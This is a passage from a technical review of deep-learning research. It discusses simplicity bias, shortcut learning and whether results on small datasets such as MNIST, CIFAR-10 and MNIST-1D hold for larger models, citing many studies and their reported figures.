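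They identified each function by its labels for 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions. They trained the network a million times and drew a million functions from the Gaussian process. The trained networks had an average error of 1.88%, and the random functions 1.61%. The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each sample. On Fashion-MNIST, the functions' probabilities under the two methods were also strongly correlated, both for an MLP and for convolutional networks.

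The overlap is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, as Jordan did on CIFAR-10, so two methods will produce the same functions at similar rates if each test image is about as hard for one method as for the other. This condition is fairly easy to meet on MNIST, where most images are easy for almost any reasonable classifier.

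Training made little difference with 10,000 digits but a large one with 16, perhaps partly because functions that fit 10,000 labels have less room to differ. The Gaussian process is also exact only for infinitely wide networks, whereas Peleg and Hein sampled finite ones. MNIST may also hide the benefit of learned features, which matter more on CIFAR-10, so a close match between training and random sampling on MNIST may not carry over to photographs.

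### Weakening the preference

A correlation between simplicity and volume doesn't prove that the preference for simple functions causes networks to generalise. To test whether it does, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Larger random weights weaken the preference in networks that use tanh, a smooth, S-shaped function, but hardly affect it in ReLU networks.

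For simple functions to dominate, the preference for them must outweigh the greater number of complex ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so there are about a thousand times as many with K = 30 as with K = 20. If P(f) falls as 2⁻ᴷ, each function with K = 30 is about a thousand times less likely than each with K = 20, and the two groups have equal total volume. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−K/2), the K = 30 group has 32 times the volume of the K = 20 group.

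Mingard and colleagues found that in tanh networks with seven binary inputs, the strength of the preference for simple functions depended on the spread of the random weights. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, random networks were about equally likely to compute functions of any complexity. When it was 8, most computed complex functions, even though each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. When the target function was simple, the networks with a standard deviation of 8 made many more errors on the other 64 inputs. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

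They repeated part of the experiment with MLPs on 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Larger starting weights and more layers both raised test error. On MNIST, random networks with larger weights also had a higher critical sample ratio, the share of images that a small change in pixel values can move into another class. When they replaced 25% or 50% of the training labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the networks with a stronger preference for simple functions had a smaller advantage.

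The image results are harder to interpret than those for binary inputs. Peleg and Hein's experiment shows that the size of the starting weights can change test accuracy by more than 12 points purely through its effect on training. Some of the extra error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 may have the same cause. For binary inputs, Mingard and colleagues had a better control. They multiplied the volume of functions at each complexity by an estimate of how likely such functions are to fit the training set, and the product predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions well. They could not do this for images because the calculation is too large.

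Mingard and colleagues ask separately why large networks generalise at all and why one network generalises better than another. They use the volume of simple functions to answer only the first question, and accept that gradient descent can add useful biases, especially by learning features. Their view therefore conflicts little with Peleg and Hein's numbers. But most of the score gaps that researchers study on CIFAR-10 are between networks that all generalise, so volume alone may explain little about them.

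### Simple statistics first

Training can also favour simplicity through the order in which a network learns. Arpit and colleagues (2017) reported that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise individual examples. If the simple patterns are enough to fit the labels, training may end before the network learns anything more complicated.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) investigated this order on CIFAR-10 by making simplified copies of the dataset. In one copy, they replaced the photographs of each class with random images that kept the class's average image and the pairwise correlations between its pixels but contained no recognisable objects. Early in training, networks trained on such a copy classified real photographs about as well as networks trained on the photographs themselves. The networks trained on photographs became more accurate than the others later, when they began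 to use more complex statistics.

In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, polynomial patterns with larger eigenvalues are learned first, and MLPs followed this order even while learning their own features. A pattern of higher degree can therefore be "simpler" in this sense than one of lower degree. If the images have a variance of 0.5 along one direction and 0.02 along another, the squared pattern in the wide direction has an eigenvalue of 0.25c₂, while the linear pattern in the narrow direction has one of 0.02c₁. Unless the constant c₁ is more than 12.5 times c₂, the network should learn the squared pattern first.

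The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the kernel, and for very wide networks the kernel depends on the architecture. The architecture and the data therefore help determine the order of learning during training, so one cannot always attribute a preference for simple functions to architecture or training alone.

### When the preference hurts

A preference for simple functions helps only if the simple function is the one we want. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) built a dataset in which the simple function is not the one we want. Each image had an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Every image in one class paired a 0 with an automobile, and every image in the other paired a 1 with a truck. A network could learn the labels from the digits, the photographs or both.

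To find out which part the networks used, Shah and colleagues randomised one half of each test image at a time. Accuracy fell to about chance when they randomly reassigned the digits, but hardly changed when they reassigned the photographs. The networks had learned to classify the images by the digit alone, although networks of the same kind can distinguish automobiles from trucks when the photograph is the only cue.

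The network probably ignores the photograph because it learns the digits first. The digits 0 and 1 are the easiest pair in MNIST by Bae and Jeong's measure, so a network can separate them early in training. The loss is then close to zero, and little gradient remains for learning to recognise vehicles. The volume hypothesis also predicts that the network will ignore the photograph, because a function that does so leaves many weights free. The stacked images therefore show that the preference for simple functions can be extreme, but they don't show whether it comes from architecture or training.

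Ordinary test accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the standard test images pair digits and vehicles in the same way as the training images. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes distrusting simple solutions to problems that have long been hard to solve. One of its methods is to train a network with very little capacity. If that network succeeds on a task that should be hard, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. Such a network would very likely succeed on the stacked images, since even a linear model can tell most 0s from 1s.

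Teney and colleagues have looked for ways to adjust how strongly networks prefer simple functions. In 2024, they found that the activation function and the size of the weights in normalisation layers control how complex a network's functions tend to be. In 2025, they used a learning procedure to design an activation function for each task. The best ones for image tasks were close to the ReLU and similar standard choices. On tabular data, some regression problems and arithmetic tasks, networks did better with activation functions that favour more complex solutions. Results on image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR may therefore overstate how useful a preference for simplicity is for learning in general.

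### Do the measures work on larger models?

Counting functions is possible only for very small networks, so researchers need other measures for larger ones. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) tests two such measures on CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match images with text and released in 2021.

The older measure, adapted from Teney and colleagues, gradually blends one image into another from a different class, adds up the changes in the model's output along the way, and divides the total by the distance between the images. Less change should mean a simpler function. Chang and colleagues argue that a function can score as simple on this measure just because its outputs are small. Their own measure splits images into coarse and fine detail, blends only one at a time, and divides the model's sensitivity to coarse detail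 by its sensitivity to fine detail. A higher ratio should mean a stronger preference for simple functions.

They then strengthened the preference in CLIP's models and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. In the ResNets they smoothed the activation function, and in the vision transformer they shrank the normalisation weights. The table compares the original settings with those that strengthen the preference. CIFAR-10.1 is the new test set Recht and colleagues collected. The last column gives accuracy under PGD, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find small pixel changes that cause errors.

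| Model | Older measure | Coarse-to-fine ratio | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-10.1 (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original | 0.31 | 1.59 | 96.0 | 90.2 | 41.2 |
| ResNet-50, stronger preference | 0.31 | 2.39 | 96.7 | 92.3 | 26.6 |
| ResNet-101, original | 0.23 | 0.57 | 96.9 | 91.6 | 33.9 |
| ResNet-101, stronger preference | 0.24 | 0.85 | 97.0 | 92.3 | 22.7 |
| Vision transformer, original | 0.32 | 3.18 | 98.1 | 93.9 | 21.7 |
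| Vision transformer, stronger preference | 0.32 | 3.31 | 98.0 | 94.7 | 17.3 |

The older measure barely responds to the change, while the new ratio rises in all three models. This is only modest support for the new measure, because smoothing the activation function should make a network less sensitive to fine detail even if the network becomes no simpler in any other sense.

The stronger preference raised accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 but lowered it under attack. On CIFAR-10.1, ResNet-50 classified 42 more of the 2,000 images correctly, a larger gain than sampling error would explain. The vision transformer gained 16, which would be statistically significant only if its two versions shared most of their errors. Chang and colleagues used these scores to pick the best setting, so the gains are probably somewhat too high.

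The gains on CIFAR-10.1 do not necessarily contradict Shah and colleagues, who linked an excessive preference for simplicity to failure on shifted data. CIFAR-10.1's photographs come from the same source as CIFAR-10's and contain no shortcut that stops working. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs with finer detail, the ResNets did best with a milder change, and the transformer did best with a slightly weaker preference than it started with.

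The new ratio also does not reliably show which architecture has the stronger preference. On CIFAR-10 images before fine-tuning, it was 0.82 for ResNet-50 and 1.12 for ResNet-101. After fine-tuning with the original activation function, the order reversed, with 1.59 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for ResNet-101.

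## Which findings on small datasets hold on larger ones?

A result on CIFAR-10 has external validity if it also holds in other settings, such as larger photographs, more classes or a different kind of data. Models ranked in nearly the same order on new CIFAR-10 test images, but those images had the same ten classes and came from the same source, so this was an easier test than a change of dataset. How well a finding holds on a different dataset depends on whether it is a ranking of models, a method that should work elsewhere, or a phenomenon in how networks behave.

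### Well-known architectures keep their order

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it. It has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, and none of the classes appear in ImageNet. They chose web images by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

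They then trained nine architectures on it from scratch, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network. Every architecture had the same limited tuning budget, so the researchers could not keep adjusting settings until the expected order appeared. The architectures ranked in exactly the same order by accuracy as on ImageNet. Accuracies were much lower, ranging from about 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%, but on both datasets the best network scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet. Across all nine, accuracy relative to AlexNet had a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets.

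The ranking was less certain on CIFAR-10. Salaudeen and Hardt trained each network three times, and the average results put the networks in the same order as on ImageNet, but the error bars of most of the best networks overlapped. CIFAR-10 can therefore confirm the large improvements in this history but not the order of the best networks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites an earlier comparison in which 16 ImageNet networks kept almost the same order on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Those networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so that result is weaker evidence about the architectures.

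### Random designs often do not

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, reached a much less encouraging result. They generated 500 convolutional networks by randomly choosing the depth, width and two other properties of each of four stages. All 500 needed about the same amount of computation per image. The researchers trained every network from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other datasets, and compared the orders using Spearman's rank correlation,

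ρ = 1 − 6 · Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of networks and dᵢ is the difference between network i's ranks on the two datasets. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. If two neighbours in a list of nine swap places, ρ is 0.98.

| Dataset | Classes | ρ with ImageNet | ρ with ImageNet cut to a similar number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
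| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

If the errors roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.48 means that the better of two random networks on CIFAR-100 is also better on ImageNet about 66% of the time. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the figure is about 47%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

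Poor training does not explain the result, although the CIFAR-10 errors were high, at about 18% to 40%. Tuggener and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 runs with 200 epochs instead of 30, and separately with first layers designed for small images. Each change brought the best error below 10%, but the correlation with ImageNet fell slightly. Random variation between runs does not explain the result either. When they trained two middling designs 250 times each, the two ranges of error hardly overlapped.

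The number of classes explains part of the disagreement. The researchers removed classes from ImageNet at random and ranked the networks again. With 100 classes left, the order was almost the same as on the full dataset, but with two it was practically unrelated, although the photographs came from the same collection. CIFAR-10's correlation with ImageNet rose to 0.45 when they used a ten-class version of ImageNet. Keeping all 1,000 classes but only ten images of each made ImageNet about as small as the ten-class version but raised the correlation much less, so the number of classes matters more here than the number of images.

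Depth also had different effects on the two datasets. The best networks on ImageNet had at least ten blocks in total, whereas on CIFAR-100 error rose with depth. Training error on CIFAR-100 rose as well, which rules out overfitting. The deeper networks were probably harder to train with the settings that all 500 networks shared. Extra width helped on both datasets.

The two studies are compatible because they compare different kinds of network. Salaudeen and Hardt ranked milestone architectures that differ in many ways and that other researchers had refined for years. Tuggener and colleagues ranked untuned variations on one basic design, and trained them on ImageNet for only ten epochs. An established architecture that clearly beats another on CIFAR-10 is therefore likely to beat it on larger datasets too, but the best depth for a network on CIFAR-10 may be a bad choice for ImageNet.

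ImageNet does not necessarily predict results on other data better than smaller datasets do. CIFAR-100's rank correlation was 0.69 with both the coral reef and the skin lesion datasets, higher than ImageNet's with either. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) compared accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on datasets collected for practical purposes. For architectures newer than VGG, a gain of ten points on ImageNet generally came with a gain of less than half a point on these datasets. The exceptions were wildlife photographs from camera traps, where the gain was about one point, and microscope images of proteins, where it was about three.

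### Architecture search on unfamiliar data

Neural architecture search designs networks automatically, and developers test most search methods on CIFAR-10. *Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets* (Geada, Towers and colleagues, 2024) introduces eight new datasets to test whether such methods work on data their developers had never seen. An AddNIST image has a different MNIST digit in each colour channel, and its label depends on the sum of the digits. A CIFARTile image consists of four CIFAR-10 photographs, and the network has to count the different classes they show. Other datasets represent words, music or chess positions as images.

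The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The search column shows the better result from two methods, PC-DARTS and DrNAS, and the last column shows random search among the same candidate designs.

| Dataset | AlexNet | ConvNeXt | Search | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddNIST | 94.9 | 38.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 |
| MultNIST (product of digits) | 94.0 | 64.2 | 98.1 | 96.6 |
| CIFARTile | 48.9 | 31.1 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
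| Language of words | 85.7 | 83.4 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| Author of text | 45.5 | 31.9 | 49.1 | 47.7 |
| Era of music | 61.4 | 57.2 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Country from satellite images | 92.5 | 72.8 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Result of chess game | 57.5 | 52.7 | 58.2 | 59.2 |

AlexNet beats ConvNeXt on all eight datasets, although ConvNeXt came second and AlexNet last on both ImageNet and ImageNot. This reversal probably has more to do with training than with the data. Geada and colleagues trained every standard network for 64 epochs with the same optimiser and learning rate, and they note that ConvNeXt might benefit from tuning. Salaudeen and Hardt had used a different optimiser for ConvNeXt and trained it for up to 600 epochs.

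Random search comes within 1.6 points of the better search method on every dataset and beats it on three, once by a single test image. The hand-chosen set of candidate designs therefore carried over well to new data, and the search methods added little.

### Predicting one dataset's training runs from another's

Differences in training settings can be more predictable across datasets than differences in design. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) collected 23,788 training runs of a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network and an MLP on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Each run lasted 15 epochs, and the runs varied in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and use of batch normalisation. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a run's final accuracy from its settings and measurements from its first five epochs.

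When they fitted this model on one dataset and applied it to the same architecture on the other, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.89. But the predicted values were far off. For ResNet-18, a predictor fitted on CIFAR-10 missed the Fashion-MNIST accuracies by 31.3 points on average, compared with 3.8 for one fitted on Fashion-MNIST. Much of this error arises because typical accuracies on the two datasets differ by about 22 points.

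These correlations are for rankings of runs within one architecture, so they cannot be compared directly with those of Tuggener and colleagues. They also don't show that the best settings for CIFAR-10 are best for Fashion-MNIST, because the predictor was given the first third of each new run. The runs varied widely in accuracy, which makes them easier to rank. Guessing the average accuracy for every ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10 would be wrong by 26.9 points on average.

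### Learning rules modelled on the brain

Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight should change, sends errors backwards through the same weights that carry signals forwards. Real neurons have no known way to do this. Feedback alignment sends the errors back through fixed random weights instead. Target propagation trains a second set of connections to compute a target activity for each layer, working backwards from the correct output. Each layer then learns to match its target.

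Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, tested learning rules including target propagation and feedback alignment on three datasets. On MNIST, every form of target propagation did slightly worse than backpropagation. The gaps were larger on CIFAR-10, although one form of target propagation roughly matched backpropagation in a fully connected network. Using locally connected networks, which lack weight sharing, improved target propagation only slightly, and feedback alignment performed poorly in them on CIFAR-10.

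All the rules did badly on ImageNet, where guessing gives an error of 99.9%.

| Learning rule, locally connected network | ImageNet error (%) |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 71.4 |
| Feedback alignment | 93.1 |
| Target propagation, both sets of connections trained together | 98.3 |
| Target propagation, trained alternately | 99.4 |

Training the two sets of connections alternately had worked better on MNIST, so even the ranking of two forms of the same rule did not carry over. Bartunov and colleagues warn against concluding that such rules can never work on ImageNet, because researchers have spent years adapting architectures and starting weights to backpropagation. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) soon reported much better ImageNet results with a rule called sign-symmetry, in which the feedback weights share the signs of the forward weights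 but not their sizes. Part of the original objection still applies to this rule, since the signs have to match.

### Pruning, activation functions and an optimiser

The original lottery ticket procedure worked on small networks but had to be changed for larger ones. As Greydanus describes it, this original form of iterative magnitude pruning resets the surviving weights to their starting values. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin reported in 2019 that the sparse networks found this way can match or beat the full network. On deeper networks, such as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this reset no longer worked reliably. Frankle and colleagues solved the problem by resetting the weights to values from early in training instead. Someone who had tested only the original procedure on ImageNet could have wrongly rejected the basic idea.

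Results on such details can also differ between small datasets. Frankle and Carbin found that a sparse network loses its advantage when its remaining weights get new random starting values. Greydanus found that a sparse network reset this way still beat the full network on MNIST-1D. Its remaining first-layer weights were adjacent more often than expected by chance, so the pattern of connections probably gave the network a useful preference for locality whatever the starting values.

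Greydanus also used MNIST-1D to design an activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. A second small network represented the function, and gradient descent adjusted that network to improve the classifier's training. This function clearly beat ReLU and other standard choices on MNIST-1D. In convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, its final test loss was only average, but it still lowered the training loss unusually fast at the start, as it had been optimised to do on MNIST-1D.

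The optimiser Muon worked well on CIFAR-10 and later on much larger models. For a layer's weight matrix, an ordinary optimiser with momentum keeps a running average M of recent gradients and subtracts a multiple of it from the weights. If M = UΣVᵀ is its singular value decomposition, Muon subtracts a multiple of approximately UVᵀ instead, so a few dominant directions cannot determine most of the step. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024 and used it to set speed records for reaching 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and then for training a small language model. Moonshot AI later trained very large language models with it, after adding weight decay and rescaling the updates.

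Simon and colleagues name Muon and Adam as optimisers that consistently beat plain gradient descent on large language models, and they list the reason as an open question. So CIFAR-10 helped find Muon even though nobody could derive from theory that it would scale. Muon may have carried over better than the activation function because it changes how any weight matrix learns, while the activation function was fitted to one small task. Nobody knows how many small-scale methods later failed and were never published, so a few successes can't establish how often such methods scale.

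### Do small models respond to data as large ones do?

Developers often choose training data for a large model by testing the options on smaller proxy models. This works if a change in the data affects both models in the same way. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption on language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained models of each size on ten training sets, including single sources such as Wikipedia and selections made by algorithms, and measured their loss on six test sets.

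Models with 57 million parameters responded to the choice of training data much as the largest ones did, although training them took 175 times less computation. They were about 13 times smaller and trained on about 13 times less text, and computation grows with the product of model size and amount of text. The smallest models, which used 370 times less computation than the largest, matched them less closely on two of the six test sets, the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA.

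A small model can be an informative proxy even on a task it does poorly. On two multiple-choice tests, small models scored no better than guessing, yet their losses rose and fell with those of the large models. Loss measures how much probability a model gives the right answer, so it can improve before the model starts to choose that answer.

Khaddaj and colleagues ran a related test on images. They gave each training image i a weight τᵢ for its effect on a particular test image, and predicted the loss on that test image after training on a subset D as

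predicted loss = Σ τᵢ, summed over the images i in D.

They estimated the weights from ResNets of different sizes, then checked how well the sums ranked the actual losses of the largest ResNet over many random subsets. On ImageNet, the rank correlation was 0.21 with weights from the largest network and 0.19 with weights from networks up to 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the correlation dropped sharply only when the proxy was more than 1,000 times smaller. Weights from the small networks ranked the losses almost as well as weights from the large one, but 0.21 is a low correlation, and better estimates might reveal differences that the current method misses.

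Data selection for a language model was more sensitive to the proxy's size. Selections based on a smaller proxy always beat random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy was small enough to train with a quarter of the large model's computation. The largest model in these experiments is tiny by current standards, so they do not establish how far the results extend to the largest models in use.

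### An effect found in language models, reproduced on MNIST

Small datasets can also help explain behaviour first seen in large models. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a behaviour they called subliminal learning. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" language model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers, which contain no references to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers that it loves cats.

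Cloud and colleagues reproduced a version of this with MLPs on MNIST. The teacher has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that play no part in its training. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher did and learns only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classifies more than 50% of MNIST's test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

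A short calculation shows why this can happen:

1. The teacher takes a small step Δ in weight space that lowers its loss on digits. Under gradient descent, Δ = −η∇L, where L is the digit loss and η the learning rate.
2. Let J contain the derivatives of the extra outputs on the noise images with respect to the weights. The teacher's step changes those outputs by about JΔ.
3. The student, still at the starting weights, takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its extra outputs and the teacher's. That step is ε·JᵀJΔ for some small ε.
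4. The student's digit loss changes by about ∇L · (ε·JᵀJΔ) = −(ε/η)·‖JΔ‖², which is never positive.

The student's step therefore lowers its digit loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever images the student trains on. The calculation requires the student and teacher to start with identical weights, and it covers only one small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) extends the analysis of the MNIST experiment to many steps and attributes the effect to gradients that stay aligned.

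The MNIST experiment shows that subliminal learning doesn't require language or a very large network, but its cause may not be the same in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect in language models by a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts a model's internal activity in one direction. When the student in the paper's MNIST test could change only its biases, which add a constant to each unit, its accuracy stayed near 10%, so a constant shift cannot explain the MNIST result. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* proposes another cause in language models, LoRA, which is a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices. But on MNIST the effect appears when all the weights are trained in the ordinary way.

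### Fruit flies and validity

Greydanus compares MNIST with the fruit fly. Geneticists made many basic discoveries in flies, peas and moulds because these organisms are cheap and breed quickly, and the Human Genome Project later used yeast and fly genomes as guides. Similarly, dropout, Adam and two influential kinds of image generator began as MNIST experiments. Greydanus also lists convolutional networks, but the paper cited for them is from 1989, five years before MNIST existed. Experiments on small datasets can also be quick. Finding and analysing lottery tickets on MNIST-1D, for example, took two days.

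Flies and humans share many genes by descent, so biologists have reason to expect shared mechanisms. The case is weaker for an MLP trained on MNIST and a language model. They share gradient descent and some building blocks, but subliminal learning suggests that similar behaviour may have different causes.

Simon and colleagues also recommend frequent, simple experiments and advise researchers to value understanding over record scores. They hypothesise that finite networks approximate the same infinitely large one, so a small network would differ from a large one mainly in having a larger approximation error. This could make small networks informative. However, they also expect a future theory of realistic deep learning to fail in many small-scale or handcrafted cases, and note that some regularities became visible only after models had grown very large. If they are right, a small experiment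 could contradict a theory that is correct for large models.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a more systematic account of what can go wrong. They treat an experiment as an attempt to measure the effect of a change a, such as a new data source, on an outcome y under a training recipe ψ:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y with the change | ψ] − E[y without it | ψ].

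They then distinguish four requirements:

- **Statistical validity:** the estimate is reliable despite the limited number of runs.
- **Internal validity:** the change really caused the difference.
- **External validity:** the effect is similar under the recipe that matters, for example at a larger scale.
- **Construct validity:** the change and the outcome correspond to what the research question is about.

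Small experiments do well on the first two, because researchers can do many runs and control everything else. The main threat is to external validity, and addressing it requires at least a few larger experiments. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. They also cite failures, mostly where the recipe changed as well as the scale. For instance, several scaling laws held only while the mix of training data stayed the same.

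A CIFAR-10 experiment used to study large models usually changes the data, architecture and training schedule at once, so it is a riskier proxy than a scaled-down version of the large model's own recipe. Construct validity can also suffer. For example, the MNIST version of subliminal learning uses digit recognition in place of a love of cats, and it is debatable whether the two measure the same thing.

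Some abilities appear only above a certain scale, and König and colleagues note that proxies below that scale cannot be used to study them. Measuring a different outcome can partly overcome this limit. On the two multiple-choice tests, Khaddaj and colleagues could predict how the larger language models would respond from the small models' losses, but not from their accuracies.

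## Do small datasets designed for the purpose separate models better?

Someone who generates a dataset to measure inductive bias, which was not the purpose of MNIST or CIFAR, can choose what structure the examples contain, how much noise obscures it and how many test examples there are. Greydanus made MNIST-1D for this purpose, and the kinds of model that all score near 99% on MNIST differ widely in accuracy on it.

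### Building MNIST-1D

Greydanus drew ten templates by hand, one per digit. Each is a list of 12 numbers that looks roughly like the digit when plotted as a line. A short program turns a template into an example:

1. Pad the template with 36 to 60 extra points.
2. Shift the signal by a random number of positions, up to 48. Points that leave one end re-enter at the other.
3. Multiply the signal by a random factor.
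4. Add random noise.
5. Use a Gaussian filter to make neighbouring values similar, so that the noise contains bumps that are easy to confuse with a digit.
6. Add a straight slope, the one-dimensional counterpart of slanting a digit.
7. Reduce the signal to 40 values.

The template fills 12 of the 48 to 72 points, so the digit covers about 7 to 10 of the 40 values and the rest are background. By default there are 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples. The training set contains 160,000 numbers, about 300 times fewer than MNIST's.

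The table gives Greydanus's test accuracies in per cent. The recurrent network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which learns how much of its hidden state to keep at each step.

| Classifier | MNIST | MNIST-1D |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94 | 32 ± 1 |
| Fully connected network | over 99 | 68 ± 2 |
| Recurrent network | over 99 | 91 ± 2 |
| Convolutional network | over 99 | 94 ± 2 |
| Human expert | over 99 | 96 ± 1 |

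The MNIST column is too coarse to compare the networks, so the next table uses the errors Yadav and Bottou measured for an MLP and VGG-11. For CIFAR-10, it uses the errors of Bachmann and colleagues' augmented MLP and ResNet-18. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between their error rates p₁ and p₂ on n test examples is √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n).

| MLP against convolutional network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST-1D |
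|---|---|---|---|
| Errors (%) | 1.61 and 0.37 | 24.6 and 6.8 | 32 and 6 |
| Gap in points | 1.24 | 17.8 | 26 |
| Error ratio | 4.4 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Gap in standard errors, full test set | 9 | 36 | 16 |
| Gap in standard errors, 1,000 test examples | 3 | 11 | 16 |

The gap between the two families in percentage points is 21 times as wide on MNIST-1D as on MNIST, but the ratio of their error rates is only slightly higher. For linear models, the ratio is lower on MNIST-1D, where logistic regression makes 2.1 times as many errors as the MLP, compared with at least 2.7 times as many on MNIST in the benchmark of Xiao and colleagues.

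The main advantage of small datasets designed for the purpose is that they need fewer test examples to separate models. One MNIST-1D example is as useful as about 30 MNIST digits or two CIFAR-10 photographs for comparing an MLP with a convolutional network. Training also takes much less compute.

### What opens the gaps

The random shifts probably matter most. Suppose a signal has four values and contains one of two patterns, A = (1, 2) or B = (2, 1), which determines its class. The other values are zero. Either pattern can start at any position and wraps around at the end.

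- **Nearest neighbour:** The squared distance from the A signal (1, 2, 0, 0) to the B signal (2, 1, 0, 0) is 2. The closest A signal at a different position is 6 away. Unless the training set contains A at exactly the same position, the nearest example is likely to have the wrong label.
- **Linear model:** Adding up the four shifted versions of A gives (3, 3, 3, 3), and so does adding up those of B. Any weighted sum of the values therefore has the same average for both classes, and no threshold can put every A on one side and every B on the other.
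- **Convolutional network:** A filter that subtracts each value from the next one has a largest response of 1 for A and 2 for B, wherever the pattern starts. One filter followed by a maximum is enough.

An MLP can represent the correct solution by using a separate detector for each position, but to learn these detectors it needs examples of each digit at each position. MNIST-1D has about 400 training examples per digit and 49 possible shifts, so there are about eight examples of each digit at each shift, all with different noise and slopes.

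Greydanus also plotted both datasets with t-SNE, a method that arranges examples in a plane so that similar ones stay close together. MNIST forms ten clear clusters, while MNIST-1D forms few. This fits the toy example and the 97% accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST, where every digit is centred.

However, the 2020 paper does not isolate the effect of the shifts, because it reports no scores for data with smaller shifts or none. Noise and the small training set may account for part of the gap. The convolutional network's accuracy falls to 56% on shuffled signals, which shows that it relies on the order of the values, but that order could help it in ways unrelated to shifts.

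### How fine a difference can it detect?

A score of 94% on 1,000 test examples has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 points either way. The convolutional network makes only about 60 errors, and the human expert about 40 per 1,000, so scores can rise only a little further. Greydanus reports that the network can match and then exceed the human score when trained on more than 4,000 examples.

The remaining errors seem to reflect real difficulty. The human and the convolutional network both erred mainly on 2s and 7s, and neither misread any 3s or 6s. A network that relied on an accidental cue in the generated signals would be less likely to make the same mistakes as a person.

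Comparisons within one model family are much less certain than comparisons between families. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained eight MLPs with 1,300 to 200,000 parameters on MNIST-1D. They repeated this 30 times for each MLP, each time with new data splits, new random seeds and a new search over training settings. They did the same with eight convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

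| | MNIST-1D, eight MLPs | CIFAR-10, eight CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, worst to best (%) | 54.0 to 64.6 | 92.3 to 95.4 |
| Standard deviation between runs (points) | 1.8 to 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Pairs that change order between two runs, of 28 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Gain from tuning on the test set (points) | 0.7 to 1.6 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

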